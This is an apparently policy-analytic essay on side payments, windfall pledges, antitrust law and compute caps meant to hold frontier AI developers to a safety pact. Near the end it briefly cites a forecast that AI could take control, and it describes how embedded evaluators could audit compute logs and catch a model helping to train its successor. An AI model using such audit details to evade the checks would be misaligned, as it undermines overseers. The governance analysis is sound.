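| Use of a model on the giver's servers | Close the account, within minutes | Work already done with the model, and answers it could use for training |
| Rented compute | End the lease, after any notice period | The models it has trained so far |
| Chips | Stop delivering more | The chips, until they are out of date |
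| Model weights or research findings | Stop sharing newer ones | Everything already shared |

The giver takes the least risk by offering access on its own servers, where it can watch how the receiver uses the model and block some uses, such as research on new models. The receiver may object to showing a competitor its work. A cloud company could host the model, as Microsoft does with Mythos, and report only breaches of the terms, though Microsoft is itself a competitor. Handing over the weights is the most dangerous option, because the receiver can remove their safeguards, continue training them, or lose them to thieves, and the giver can do nothing about it.

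Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could also compensate a laggard with access but not the underlying knowledge, though they do not model this. Such access would probably work like cash. A laggard that stopped building its own models and sold products based on the leader's would fall further behind every month. Once it could no longer catch up, the leader could unfairly raise the price or cut off access. A laggard that expects this will keep its own research going.

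In a pact, the leader could let the laggard use its current model and place the weights of an older one with a trustee, who would hand them over if the leader cut off access without good reason. The laggard would then have something to restart with, and the leader would have less to gain by cheating. But the trustee would be releasing a strong model to a developer that was about to start racing. Using an older model would reduce that danger, but it would also give the laggard less protection.

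## Do windfall pledges give developers a reason to stay?

Whoever provides cash, compute or model access gives up something from the start. A windfall clause is a promise to give away a share of extreme profits, so a developer that signs one gives up almost nothing until it is very rich. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a promise so that the whole world would share the gains if a few companies came to earn most of the income from advanced AI. The proposal was mainly about fairness, but other researchers have since asked whether such a pledge would also make developers more careful.

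### What a developer would give, and to whom

The amount a firm owes depends on its yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues give example rates that work like income tax brackets.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
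| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

*The Windfall Clause* treats profits above 1 per cent of world output as a windfall, though payments begin at 0.1 per cent. A firm that earned 2 per cent of world output would give away about a tenth of its profit. In the paper's worked example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, owes about $488 billion for that year. Only Saudi Aramco earned enough in 2018 to owe anything. World output is now more than $100 trillion, so payments would begin at a yearly profit of over $100 billion, far more than Anthropic earns.

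The 1 per cent bracket would get firms used to paying. A firm that had kept its promise for years would also find it harder to argue that it never meant the promise to be binding.

The firm would sign a contract with "distributors", organisations that receive the money and spend it for the public. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether distributors would hand out cash, pay for health programmes or do something else. They expect developers to sign because a pledge would please customers and governments and help them recruit researchers.

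### A gift to the public does not reward a member

Under a windfall pledge, the winner pays the public whether it kept to a safety pact or broke it, so the pledge doesn't reward developers for staying. It can help a pact only by making victory worth less to the winner, or by making a rival's victory less bad for the losers.

Suppose a developer has a 25 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100 inside a pact and a 35 per cent chance outside it. Leaving is worth 10. If the developer has pledged half of the prize to the public, leaving is worth only 5, provided the pledge still holds after it leaves. If leaving cancelled the pledge, the developer's expected winnings would rise from 12.5 to 35, so leaving would be worth 22.5, more than twice as much as with no pledge.

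A smaller prize doesn't always make a developer more careful, because the developer also has less to lose in a disaster. The shortcut that raised a developer's chance of winning from 25 to 30 per cent was worth taking if the chance of disaster was below about 17 per cent, and that limit is the same whether the prize is 100 or 50. If the developer would also lose 50 of what it already has in a disaster, halving the prize from 100 to 50 lowers the limit from about 6 per cent to about 4 per cent.

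### How a pledge changes the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall pledge to the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins, and each firm values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

Bova and colleagues mainly use the version in which every firm knows all the firms' capabilities when it chooses its safety level. The leader then takes as much care as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.25, enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up can win only by going below 0.25, so winning is worth at most 0.25 to it. Losing is also worth 0.25, half the leader's safety level, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader took any more care, the runner-up would cut its own safety and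 win. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a pledge, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. The firms' "donation enmity", d, is 0 if they value the gift as much as money they keep, and 1 if it is worth no more to them than a disaster. The firms then behave as if enmity had fallen from e to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

Suppose both firms pledge half the prize and value money given away at 80 per cent of money kept (d = 0.2). The runner-up then minds losing less, so enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. This lets the leader be more careful, and its safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Although the leader gives away half of what it wins, its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81 because a disaster is much less likely. The runner-up's payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.59.

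All of this depends on the firms valuing the gift. If d is 1, as it is for a company that cares only about its own profits, enmity stays at its original level however much the firms pledge. A pledge would then cost the company money without making anyone safer.

The pledge also has to be large. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets, a winner whose profit equalled 2 per cent of world output would give away about 10 per cent of that profit. With d still at 0.2, that would raise the leader's safety only from 0.5 to about 0.55.

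### When firms would sign

Bova and colleagues first suppose that firms decide early whether to sign, before anyone knows who is ahead. To guarantee full safety at that stage, the firms must pledge the whole prize, so that no firm gains anything by winning. Each firm then trades an uncertain payoff from the race for the certain value of the gift, and signs if it values the gift at least as much as that payoff.

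The table applies their formulas to races with a capability ceiling of 2 and enmity of 0.5.

| Firms | Chance of disaster without a pledge | Least a firm must value the gift, compared with keeping the prize | Races in which the leader is fully safe without a pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 58% | 56% |
| 3 | 32% | 46% | 42% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% | 24% |
| 10 | 65% | 19% | 6% |

Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because the race they would give up is worth less to them. More competitors, greater enmity and closely matched capabilities all make firms more willing to sign. In the table's cases with three or more firms, a firm would sign even if it valued the gift slightly less than a rival's victory, which it values half as much as its own.

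Bova and colleagues then consider firms that decide whether to pledge after learning who is ahead. If the leader would otherwise have to cut corners, it often wants a pledge too. In the example with a lead of 0.25, the leader does best if the firms pledge about 56 per cent of the prize, the smallest share that lets it take every precaution. Its payoff then rises to 0.89. Whenever a pledge benefits the leader, it also benefits the losers. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw from an early pledge after learning one another's capabilities.

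That conclusion looks too strong. A leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution anyway, so a pledge only costs it money, and with two firms this happens in 56 per cent of races. If two firms had pledged the whole prize and valued money given away at 80 per cent of money kept, the leader would prefer no pledge in 64 per cent of races. With ten firms it would prefer no pledge in only 11 per cent, so the conclusion holds up better in crowded races. Bova and colleagues compared how much firms could dislike giving the money away and still accept a pledge, on average, early and late in the race, which doesn't show how often a particular leader would want to get out of its pledge.

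They also assume that the pledge binds nobody until every competitor has signed. One firm's withdrawal therefore ends all the pledges, whereas the usual test of stability measures what a firm gains by leaving while the others stay. By the same formulas, if the firms pledge the whole prize, the leader in the two-firm race prefers to end all the pledges once its lead exceeds 0.4. If it could leave while the runner-up stayed pledged, it would prefer to do so once its lead exceeded 0.3, because a runner-up that must still give away its winnings has less reason to overtake.

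Requiring every firm to sign before the pledges take effect stops firms from free riding on the others' pledges, but it also lets any one firm block the arrangement. Having more firms makes an agreement more valuable and a refusal more likely. For example, a pledge among American developers would never take effect if it required the signature of a Chinese competitor that did not want to sign.

The model ends when a developer wins, so it doesn't cover whether the winner then keeps its pledge to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a firm with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world and might use its money and technology to defeat a lawsuit. They suggest giving the windfall's distributors shares in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court. Both would have to be in place before the windfall arrived.

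### Investors and executives

A pledge could put careful developers at a disadvantage if investors preferred companies that had not signed, which could pay them more of a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. They suggest that a signatory pay in shares and be free to sell new shares with a stronger claim on the windfall than the public has. But a developer could use this exemption to escape the pledge. If it signed with 100 shares and then sold 300 exempt ones, the pledge would cover only a quarter of its profits, and it could use the money it raised to buy back the original shares. Requiring every competitor to sign is a better answer, because investors could no longer choose a company that had not signed.

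A windfall pledge probably costs investors more now than it did in 2020. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm with a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, that pledge would cost about $649 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. If investors put the chance at 20 per cent and expected the same payments to start in ten years, the pledge would cost about $340 billion, more than a fifth of Anthropic's valuation in November. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that firms would become less willing to sign as a windfall looked more likely.

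*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a pledge might also make executives race harder. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns a tenth of the winning company gets a tenth of its profits. If the company gives away half, the executive gets only a twentieth, but may also decide which good causes receive the donated half. An executive with strong political views might prefer that. Rivals would have more to fear from losing, because the winner could spend trillions on causes they oppose.

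If firms valued their own giving more than a rival's, this would undo the benefit that Bova and colleagues found, since they assume that a firm values the gift equally whoever wins. Suppose each firm values its own giving as much as money it keeps, and a rival's giving a fifth as much. If each firm pledges half the prize, enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and the safety of a leader that is 0.25 ahead falls from 0.5 to about 0.38.

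O'Keefe and colleagues would give the money to independent distributors, so that the executive would not decide how it is spent. But they also consider giving firms some influence over the spending to win their support. Even with an independent trust, managers would have a good deal of say in how it is set up. The essay itself proposes that all developers name the same recipients in advance, such as every person on Earth in equal shares, so that the same people would benefit whichever developer won.

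### Paying the members instead

The essay also considers giving windfall money to investors in every company building AGI. It predicts that this would weaken the incentive to race but would probably break antitrust law. A safety pact could go further and pay the developers themselves, but only those that kept its terms.

Suppose four developers are competing for a prize of 100, and the winner owes 40 whether or not it kept the terms. Each of the other three is owed a third of the 40 unless it broke the terms. Each developer has a 25 per cent chance of winning if all four keep the terms, and a 35 per cent chance if it alone breaks them. The table compares this arrangement with others and leaves out the risk of disaster.

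| Who receives the 40 | Expected payoff from keeping the terms | From breaking them | Gain from breaking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as there is no pledge | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| The public | 15 | 21 | 6 |
| The losers, whatever they did | 25 | 29.7 | 4.7 |
| Losers that kept the terms | 25 | 21 | −4 |

Only the last arrangement makes staying the better choice, because unlike the ordinary revenue pool, it takes something away from a developer that leaves. It still fails for a confident front-runner. If breaking the terms adds ten percentage points to a developer's chance of winning, the arrangement works only until that chance reaches 55 per cent. Beyond that, the developer expects to win too often for a loser's share to keep it in the pact.

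Forfeited shares should go to the public, because if the remaining members divided them, each would profit from accusing a rival. Evaluators would have to judge each developer's compliance before anyone knew who would win, or the winner could dispute their findings to avoid paying. If a developer could break the terms and also refuse to pay, it would expect 35 from breaking them, the same as with no pledge.

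### A fund that fills during the race

Windfall pledges pay out only after a developer has won the race. Kapelko's *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (June 2026) proposed a fund that developers would pay into while they were still competing. An independent matchmaker would pair developers that could gain by sharing compute, data or research findings, and charge them a fee for each deal. The fee would be a Pigouvian tax, a charge for the harm an action does to others. Here the harm is that a deal speeds up both developers and leaves less time to make their AI safe. The matchmaker would spend the fees on alignment research.

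Kapelko builds on a 2025 model by Tan in which developers sometimes launch an AI to avoid being beaten, even though launching has a negative expected value. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the Suicide Region. Faster alignment research makes a launch safer, which shrinks the region. Kapelko proves that the region closes in a finite time if the deals continue and little of the funded research makes AI more capable. When most of the progress comes from the fund, doubling the flow of deals shortens the time to closure by only about 29 per cent. The fund therefore has to start well before the leading developer reaches the point of launching.

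Participation would be voluntary. Developers would benefit from using the matchmaker if its fee were less than the value the deal adds for them, and less than they would spend on finding a partner and checking its conduct themselves. Once two developers had met, they could deal directly to avoid later fees, so the matchmaker would expel any that did. The threat of expulsion would deter a developer that expects many more deals, but not one that expects to win the race soon.

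Nobody in this scheme pays a developer to hold back, so a developer could pay every fee and still race at full speed. The fund would help a pact indirectly if it made safety research faster. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, reaching the safety threshold sooner makes pacing worthwhile without payments.

The matchmaker probably could not set the right fee and still attract any business. Suppose two years of safety research give a 63 per cent chance of a safe launch, and a deal brings the launch forward by a month. On Kapelko's assumptions about how safety improves with time, this lowers the chance by about 1.5 percentage points. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the fee should be about $150 billion. Two companies worth $1.5 trillion each would agree to that only if the deal raised their combined value by more than 5 per cent, and they would owe the fee in cash for a gain that might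 exist only on paper. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion, the fee should be about $1.5 trillion, which would rightly stop the deal, but the fund would then collect nothing.

The fund could also make matters worse. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, may help developers build stronger models as well as safer ones. Kapelko shows that if more than a certain share of the funded research leaks into capability, increasing the number of deals cannot make the scheme work. In a stricter version of the calculation, a very large fund does harm if there is any leakage at all. The matchmaker would therefore have to measure the leakage from each project, and researchers have no agreed way of doing so for interpretability.

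Kapelko has not estimated the main quantities from data or extended the proofs to developers that anticipate how quickly safety research will improve. The matchmaker's power to exclude developers may be more useful to a pact than the matchmaker's fund. If the matchmaker arranged deals only for members that kept the pact's terms, access to those deals would be a side payment. The pact would still have to limit what members did with the extra speed.

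### What developers have pledged so far

No frontier developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause, or any other binding promise to share extreme profits with the public or its rivals. OpenAI came close with a rule, cited by O'Keefe and colleagues, that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and gave the rest to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI replaced that cap with ordinary shares when it restructured in 2025.

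International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth and that staff have committed shares as well. This suggests that they value money given away, which is the condition that makes a pledge work in Bova and colleagues' model. But the pledge does not cover other shareholders' profits, and it lets the founders choose the causes, which could make rivals race harder. The company itself has committed $200 million to research on economic policy, according to Fortune (2026), but that sum is fixed and will not grow with its profits.

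The closest thing to a recipient of windfall pledges is the Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on Earth would hold a share. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, has been researching how to design such a fund, but no developer has promised the trust part of any windfall.

AI developers have so far dropped voluntary promises when keeping them became burdensome. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to delay potentially dangerous work unilaterally even without a significant lead over a competitor, according to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026). The commitment was never binding, and Anthropic still delayed a model nine months later, but a windfall pledge would require much more of it.

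## Are such payments legal, and could they be enforced?

Developers would find it harder to break a promise that a court could enforce. But courts enforce only lawful contracts, and an agreement between rivals to slow down may not be lawful, with or without payments.

### How American law treats an agreement to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing, market sharing and limits on output, as illegal per se, regardless of why the firms made the agreement or whether it did any good.

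An agreement to train more slowly or release models later looks like a limit on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that a formal agreement to pause risks being illegal per se. The law firm Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument could save such an agreement once a court classed it as a naked restraint, meaning one whose sole purpose is to restrict production. The firm expects a court to view developers much more favorably if they invest in safety research together but set their timetables independently.

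Good motives have not helped much in past antitrust cases. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to take on new poor defendants until the city raised their fees. It held the boycott illegal per se, however deserving their cause.

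Customers who win an antitrust case collect three times what they lost, and they can collect all of it from any one of the companies involved. If a pact cost 40 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, they would lose $960 million, and a single member could owe them $2.88 billion. Legal risk also reduces the surplus that holds a pact together. The three-firm pact in the earlier example had a surplus of $5 billion, but a one-in-four chance of a $24 billion judgment is an expected loss of $6 billion.

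The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects competitors that do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and members that have notified the government owe only actual damages if they lose. Joint work on safety could qualify, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict output and most promises that limit members' research outside the venture. Two developers could therefore run a safety laboratory together under the Act, but it would not protect a promise that each would slow its own research. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the Act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce risk, for a fixed time and subject to review.

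### What a payment adds

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A developer that slows down on its own does not break it, even if rivals then do the same. Plaintiffs who can show only that companies behaved alike usually lose. Paying a rival to hold back would be strong evidence of an agreement.

A payment also makes the purpose of the agreement look worse. FTC v. Actavis (2013) concerned a patent on AndroGel, a testosterone gel. Solvay Pharmaceuticals, which held the patent, had sued companies that planned cheaper generic versions. In a 2006 settlement, Actavis agreed to stay out of the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and to promote AndroGel to doctors. Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce competition law, argued that the promotion was worth little and that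 Solvay was really paying for the delay.

Such a deal can benefit both companies at their customers' expense. Suppose a drug earns its maker 100 a year without competition. If a generic enters and prices fall, the maker earns 40 and the generic company 20. If the maker instead pays the generic company between 20 and 60 a year to stay out, both earn more than they would by competing. Their combined gain of 40 comes from customers who keep paying the high price.

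The FTC wanted courts to presume that such payments are illegal, but the Supreme Court refused and told courts to use the rule of reason. It said the danger to competition depends on the size of the payment, how it compares with the legal costs the payer saves, whether it pays for real services, and whether anything else justifies it.

One AI developer could pay a rival to stop and then race on alone, as a firm does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which makes nobody safer. A court would have to decide whether a side payment was part of a deal like that or a real safety pact. The case for a safety pact would be stronger if the payer was also holding back and the payment covered only what the recipient lost through restraint. In the three-firm pact, the leader needed 10 to stay but received 11.67 under an equal split of the surplus, and the extra 1.67 would be hard to justify in court.

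The Actavis settlement involved a patent, which allows its owner to exclude competitors. A pact between developers would lack that justification, so a court might treat it more harshly. In Palmer v. BRG of Georgia (1990), a national bar-exam preparation company agreed to leave the Georgia market to a local rival, which paid it $100 per student and 40 per cent of any revenue above $350 a student. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400, and the Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face. A revenue pool in which the loser stopped developing models would look much like that agreement.

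Payment in compute or model access would probably not be legally safer than cash. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that a drug maker's promise not to launch its own generic counted as a payment under Actavis, although no cash changed hands.

Calculating the payments creates another problem, because each member would have to reveal how much it expected to earn outside the pact. Antitrust authorities are especially wary of competitors exchanging such forecasts. An independent accountant could collect the figures and tell each member only what it owed or was due.

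### Cartel or public service?

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014 they and Daimler had agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides, and had assured one another that none would clean the exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. The Commission had never before treated an agreement about technical development alone as a cartel.

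Critics of a safety pact could point out that the carmakers' engineers also had reasons for agreeing, and that customers lost a better product. Supporters could answer that the carmakers agreed to be less careful, whereas AI developers would agree to be more careful. Both points are fair. The fine rests on the principle that rivals may not agree to stop improving something customers value, and most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers value more capable models. The Commission did tell the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were lawful, including a common design for the pipe used to fill the tank.

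The argument that a safety pact is pro-competitive is that it could prevent a disaster that would damage the market. A catastrophe could leave customers with no products at all, and if people come to distrust AI, they will buy less of it. Felstead also thinks a court might be more lenient towards pauses triggered by evaluations and monitored by outsiders, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies.

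But under the rule of reason, courts usually weigh effects on competition, not benefits to the world at large. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objects to counting such benefits at all, arguing that the Professional Engineers decision may rule it out, that the agencies lack the expertise, and that other social goals would soon be used to excuse other restraints. Courts have not been entirely consistent, however. In 1993 a federal appeals court reviewed an agreement among leading universities not to compete for poorer students with larger scholarships, and told the trial court to consider whether the agreement widened access to education.

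Safety benefits are a stronger legal defence when they also improve the product, as when developers test one another's models or warn one another about attacks. They are a weaker defence of an agreement to slow down, because the main reason for such an agreement is to protect people outside the market. Legislators are better placed than judges to decide how much competition to give up to protect them.

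### The dispute since September

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

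Competition officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect existing companies from newcomers. His predecessor Lina Khan said that existing laws already covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who was overseeing the division as associate attorney general, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, collected these replies.

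Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). But Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several lawful ways to work on safety together, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, on behalf of all such customers in the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that the agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable. In the complaint, quoted in CBS News's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that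 rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. American law has long protected competitors that lobby the government together.

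The suit's weak point is proving an agreement, since the public endorsements had little substance and each company that paused did so alone. The plaintiffs also have to show that a slowdown has already harmed subscribers. Payments between companies would make both points much easier to prove and might invite more suits like this one.

Most of the antitrust experts on the Chamber of Commerce's panel opposed an antitrust exemption, and the most common view was that official guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One of them warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anti-competitive standards.

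Neither the Justice Department nor the FTC appears to have issued antitrust guidance on pacing. The Justice Department was reportedly considering such guidance in September, but its AI guidance of 3 December is instead about how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI (Eslinger, 2026, *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo*). The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and have since asked the public what should replace them.

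Guidance from the federal agencies would not settle whether the payments are legal, because it covers only when those agencies would sue. Subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue, although courts may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive. Only Congress can create an exemption, and an American exemption would not bind the European Commission. Democrats take control of both houses in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to change the prospects for AI legislation, though the White House may resist.

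A president could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment. The president would have to want a slowdown, and Trump does not.

### How the design changes the risk

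Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that makes a pause depend on evidence of danger:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

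Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. The table gives Felstead's view of their antitrust risk and an inference about the likely effect of adding payments.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Effect of adding payments between developers |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, as there is no agreement | Creates the agreement that was missing |
| Developers sign an agreement to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se | Makes the agreement look more like a cartel |
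| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate | Links the separate contracts together |
| A law requires the pause | Very low | Hardly needed, as no developer can leave |

The separate contracts are still risky because one developer's failed test stops another's work. Felstead also raises a broader problem for any pact. The commitments, duties to notify, checks and penalties that make a pause work also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

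Auditors can be liable too. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for makers of plastic additives and monitored their agreements on prices and quotas, although it sold no additives. The European Commission fined it €348,000 in 2009, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2015. An auditor that ran a pact later judged illegal could also be fined, as could whoever handled the payments.

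Developers might also attach a restraint to a lawful joint project. The restraint can avoid being illegal per se if it is ancillary, meaning it supports a legitimate collaboration and is reasonably necessary to it. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* argues that this rule should protect many arrangements between chemical companies. Suppose Anthropic lets Google test an unreleased model on condition that Google does not use it to train its own. The condition serves the testing, because Anthropic would not share the model without it. A condition that Google also slow down its unrelated research would not serve the testing.

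### Keeping promises without a court

A court will not order a company to honour an illegal agreement, and EU law makes such agreements void. But a court can still enforce a lawful sale attached to one. In Kelly v. Kosuga (1959), a buyer refused to pay for onions because the sellers had also promised to keep other onions off the market, and the US Supreme Court made him pay.

When a side payment takes the form of leased chips, a court might enforce the lease but not an illegal promise to hold back AI development that came with it. A supplier that cut off a developer for racing would then be breaking the lease and could owe damages, while the developer would owe nothing for racing. The supplier would do better with a short lease that it could decline to renew.

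The other arrangements have to work mostly or entirely without a judge. Suppose holding back costs a developer $1 billion a month, the other members pay it $1.2 billion a month, and evaluators need three months to catch cheating.

If the payments are monthly, the developer can race secretly for three months and save $3 billion while still collecting them. Once caught, it loses the payments, but they exceeded the cost of its restraint by only $0.2 billion a month. That loss would take 15 months to cancel the $3 billion gain, so the payments deter cheating only if the developer expects the pact to last at least that long after its cheating is discovered.

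The members could instead pay into escrow, where a neutral agent holds the money and releases it when certain conditions are met. If the agent releases each payment three months late, a developer that cheats gains $3 billion but forfeits the $3.6 billion paid in during those months, so it does better to keep its word. The recipient can also see that the money exists before it holds back. The delay has to be about as long as evaluators need to catch a cheat, so faster checks would tie up less money.

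Escrow does not restrain members that make payments but receive none. They could post a bond, a deposit they forfeit if they break the terms. The bond must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of being caught. If cheating is worth $3 billion and evaluators catch 60 per cent of cheats, the bond must exceed $5 billion.

Bonds become impractical for a developer close to winning. The developer in the earlier example that expected to gain $50 billion by leaving would have to post a bond of more than $83 billion, nearly two thirds of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June. A bond also would not deter a developer that expects money to stop mattering to it soon.

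Money held in escrow or posted as a bond is still subject to the law. A court could order the escrow agent to freeze it, and subscribers who won damages could try to collect from it. Judges usually refuse to help either side of an illegal bargain, so whoever held the money might end up keeping it.

A government fund set up by Congress would avoid most of these problems. The government would make a separate contract with each developer, so the developers would not need an agreement among themselves. Congress has paid farmers this way since 1985 through the Conservation Reserve Program, which gives them a yearly rent to leave land uncultivated for 10 to 15 years. A farmer who breaks the contract generally has to repay the money with interest. Under the False Claims Act, a developer that knowingly lied to obtain federal money could also owe three times the government's loss.

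The economist JunJie Wu estimated in 2000 that for every 100 acres of cropland the farmers retired under the programme in the central United States, they brought about 20 acres of other land into cultivation. Similarly, a developer paid to shut down one project might start another, which a fund can miss.

| Arrangement | What a cheat loses | If the pact is illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Small monthly payments | Later payments | Nobody can enforce them, and they are still evidence of an agreement |
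| Payments held in escrow | Recent and later payments | The agent may share the liability |
| Forfeitable bonds | Its own deposit | A court could freeze the deposits |
| Government fund | Later grants, plus repayment and penalties | The problem should not arise if Congress authorises the fund |

Taxpayers may well resent paying some of the world's richest companies to be careful. Congress could instead raise the money from the developers, for example through a levy on the compute they use to research more capable models, but if it could pass that levy, it could probably also pass Amodei's law.

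### Paying for something that others can see

All these arrangements need a condition that someone can check before anyone pays. "Develops responsibly" is too vague, because the parties would keep arguing over whether a developer had met it. Release dates are easy to check, but a developer could keep its best model in-house and use it for research. A limit on the computing power used to make models more capable comes closer to what a safety pact is for.

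AI Futures, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a plan for such a limit in November. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company do three things:

1. Log every job that runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours and, depending on the kind of job, details such as the user, the model and the data.
2. Sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers, after converting different chips into a common unit. Idle chips count separately.
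3. Publish the shares, which an independent auditor checks.

The companies would then move computing power out of capability research. In the plan's example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute, raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent, and gives more to safety research and to systems that catch misuse. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself ever faster, by about a year. They call the estimate rough, are not confident in the details, and think a year's delay would probably not be enough by itself to prevent AI from taking control.

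Shifting computing power from research to customers could make side payments much smaller. A developer that is short of capacity, as Anthropic was in the spring, could sell the capacity it no longer used for research. Its loss would be the future value of that research, minus the income from the extra customers. The shift might also help in court, because customers would get more service now in exchange for slower improvement. A judge could still object that the companies had agreed not to compete on improvement.

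The definition of capability research matters more than the percentage. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This prevents a developer from relabelling its research as safety work, and it closes the loophole in donating compute for safety alone. But it also puts useful safety research under the cap, including some interpretability research, which a developer near its limit might cut first.

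A cap on the share of compute used for capability research would also let a developer do more of that research by buying more chips. Under a 15 per cent cap, a developer with a million chips could use 150,000 for capability research. If it bought another million to serve customers, it could use 300,000. A pact could instead set the limit in chip-hours, or lower the percentage as a company grew. It should pay a fixed amount for staying below the limit, so that developers don't gain by overstating their plans.

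### What embedded evaluators could check

Logs are reliable only if the people who keep them are honest. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that companies follow their safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models' alignment, including the processes used to train them. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

With that kind of access, evaluators could compare a company's logs with its electricity use and its list of chips. They could sample jobs marked as customer service and see what they actually did. They could also check whether a newly trained model was already helping to build the next one, which Anthropic's 14-day rule forbids and which nobody could detect from outside.

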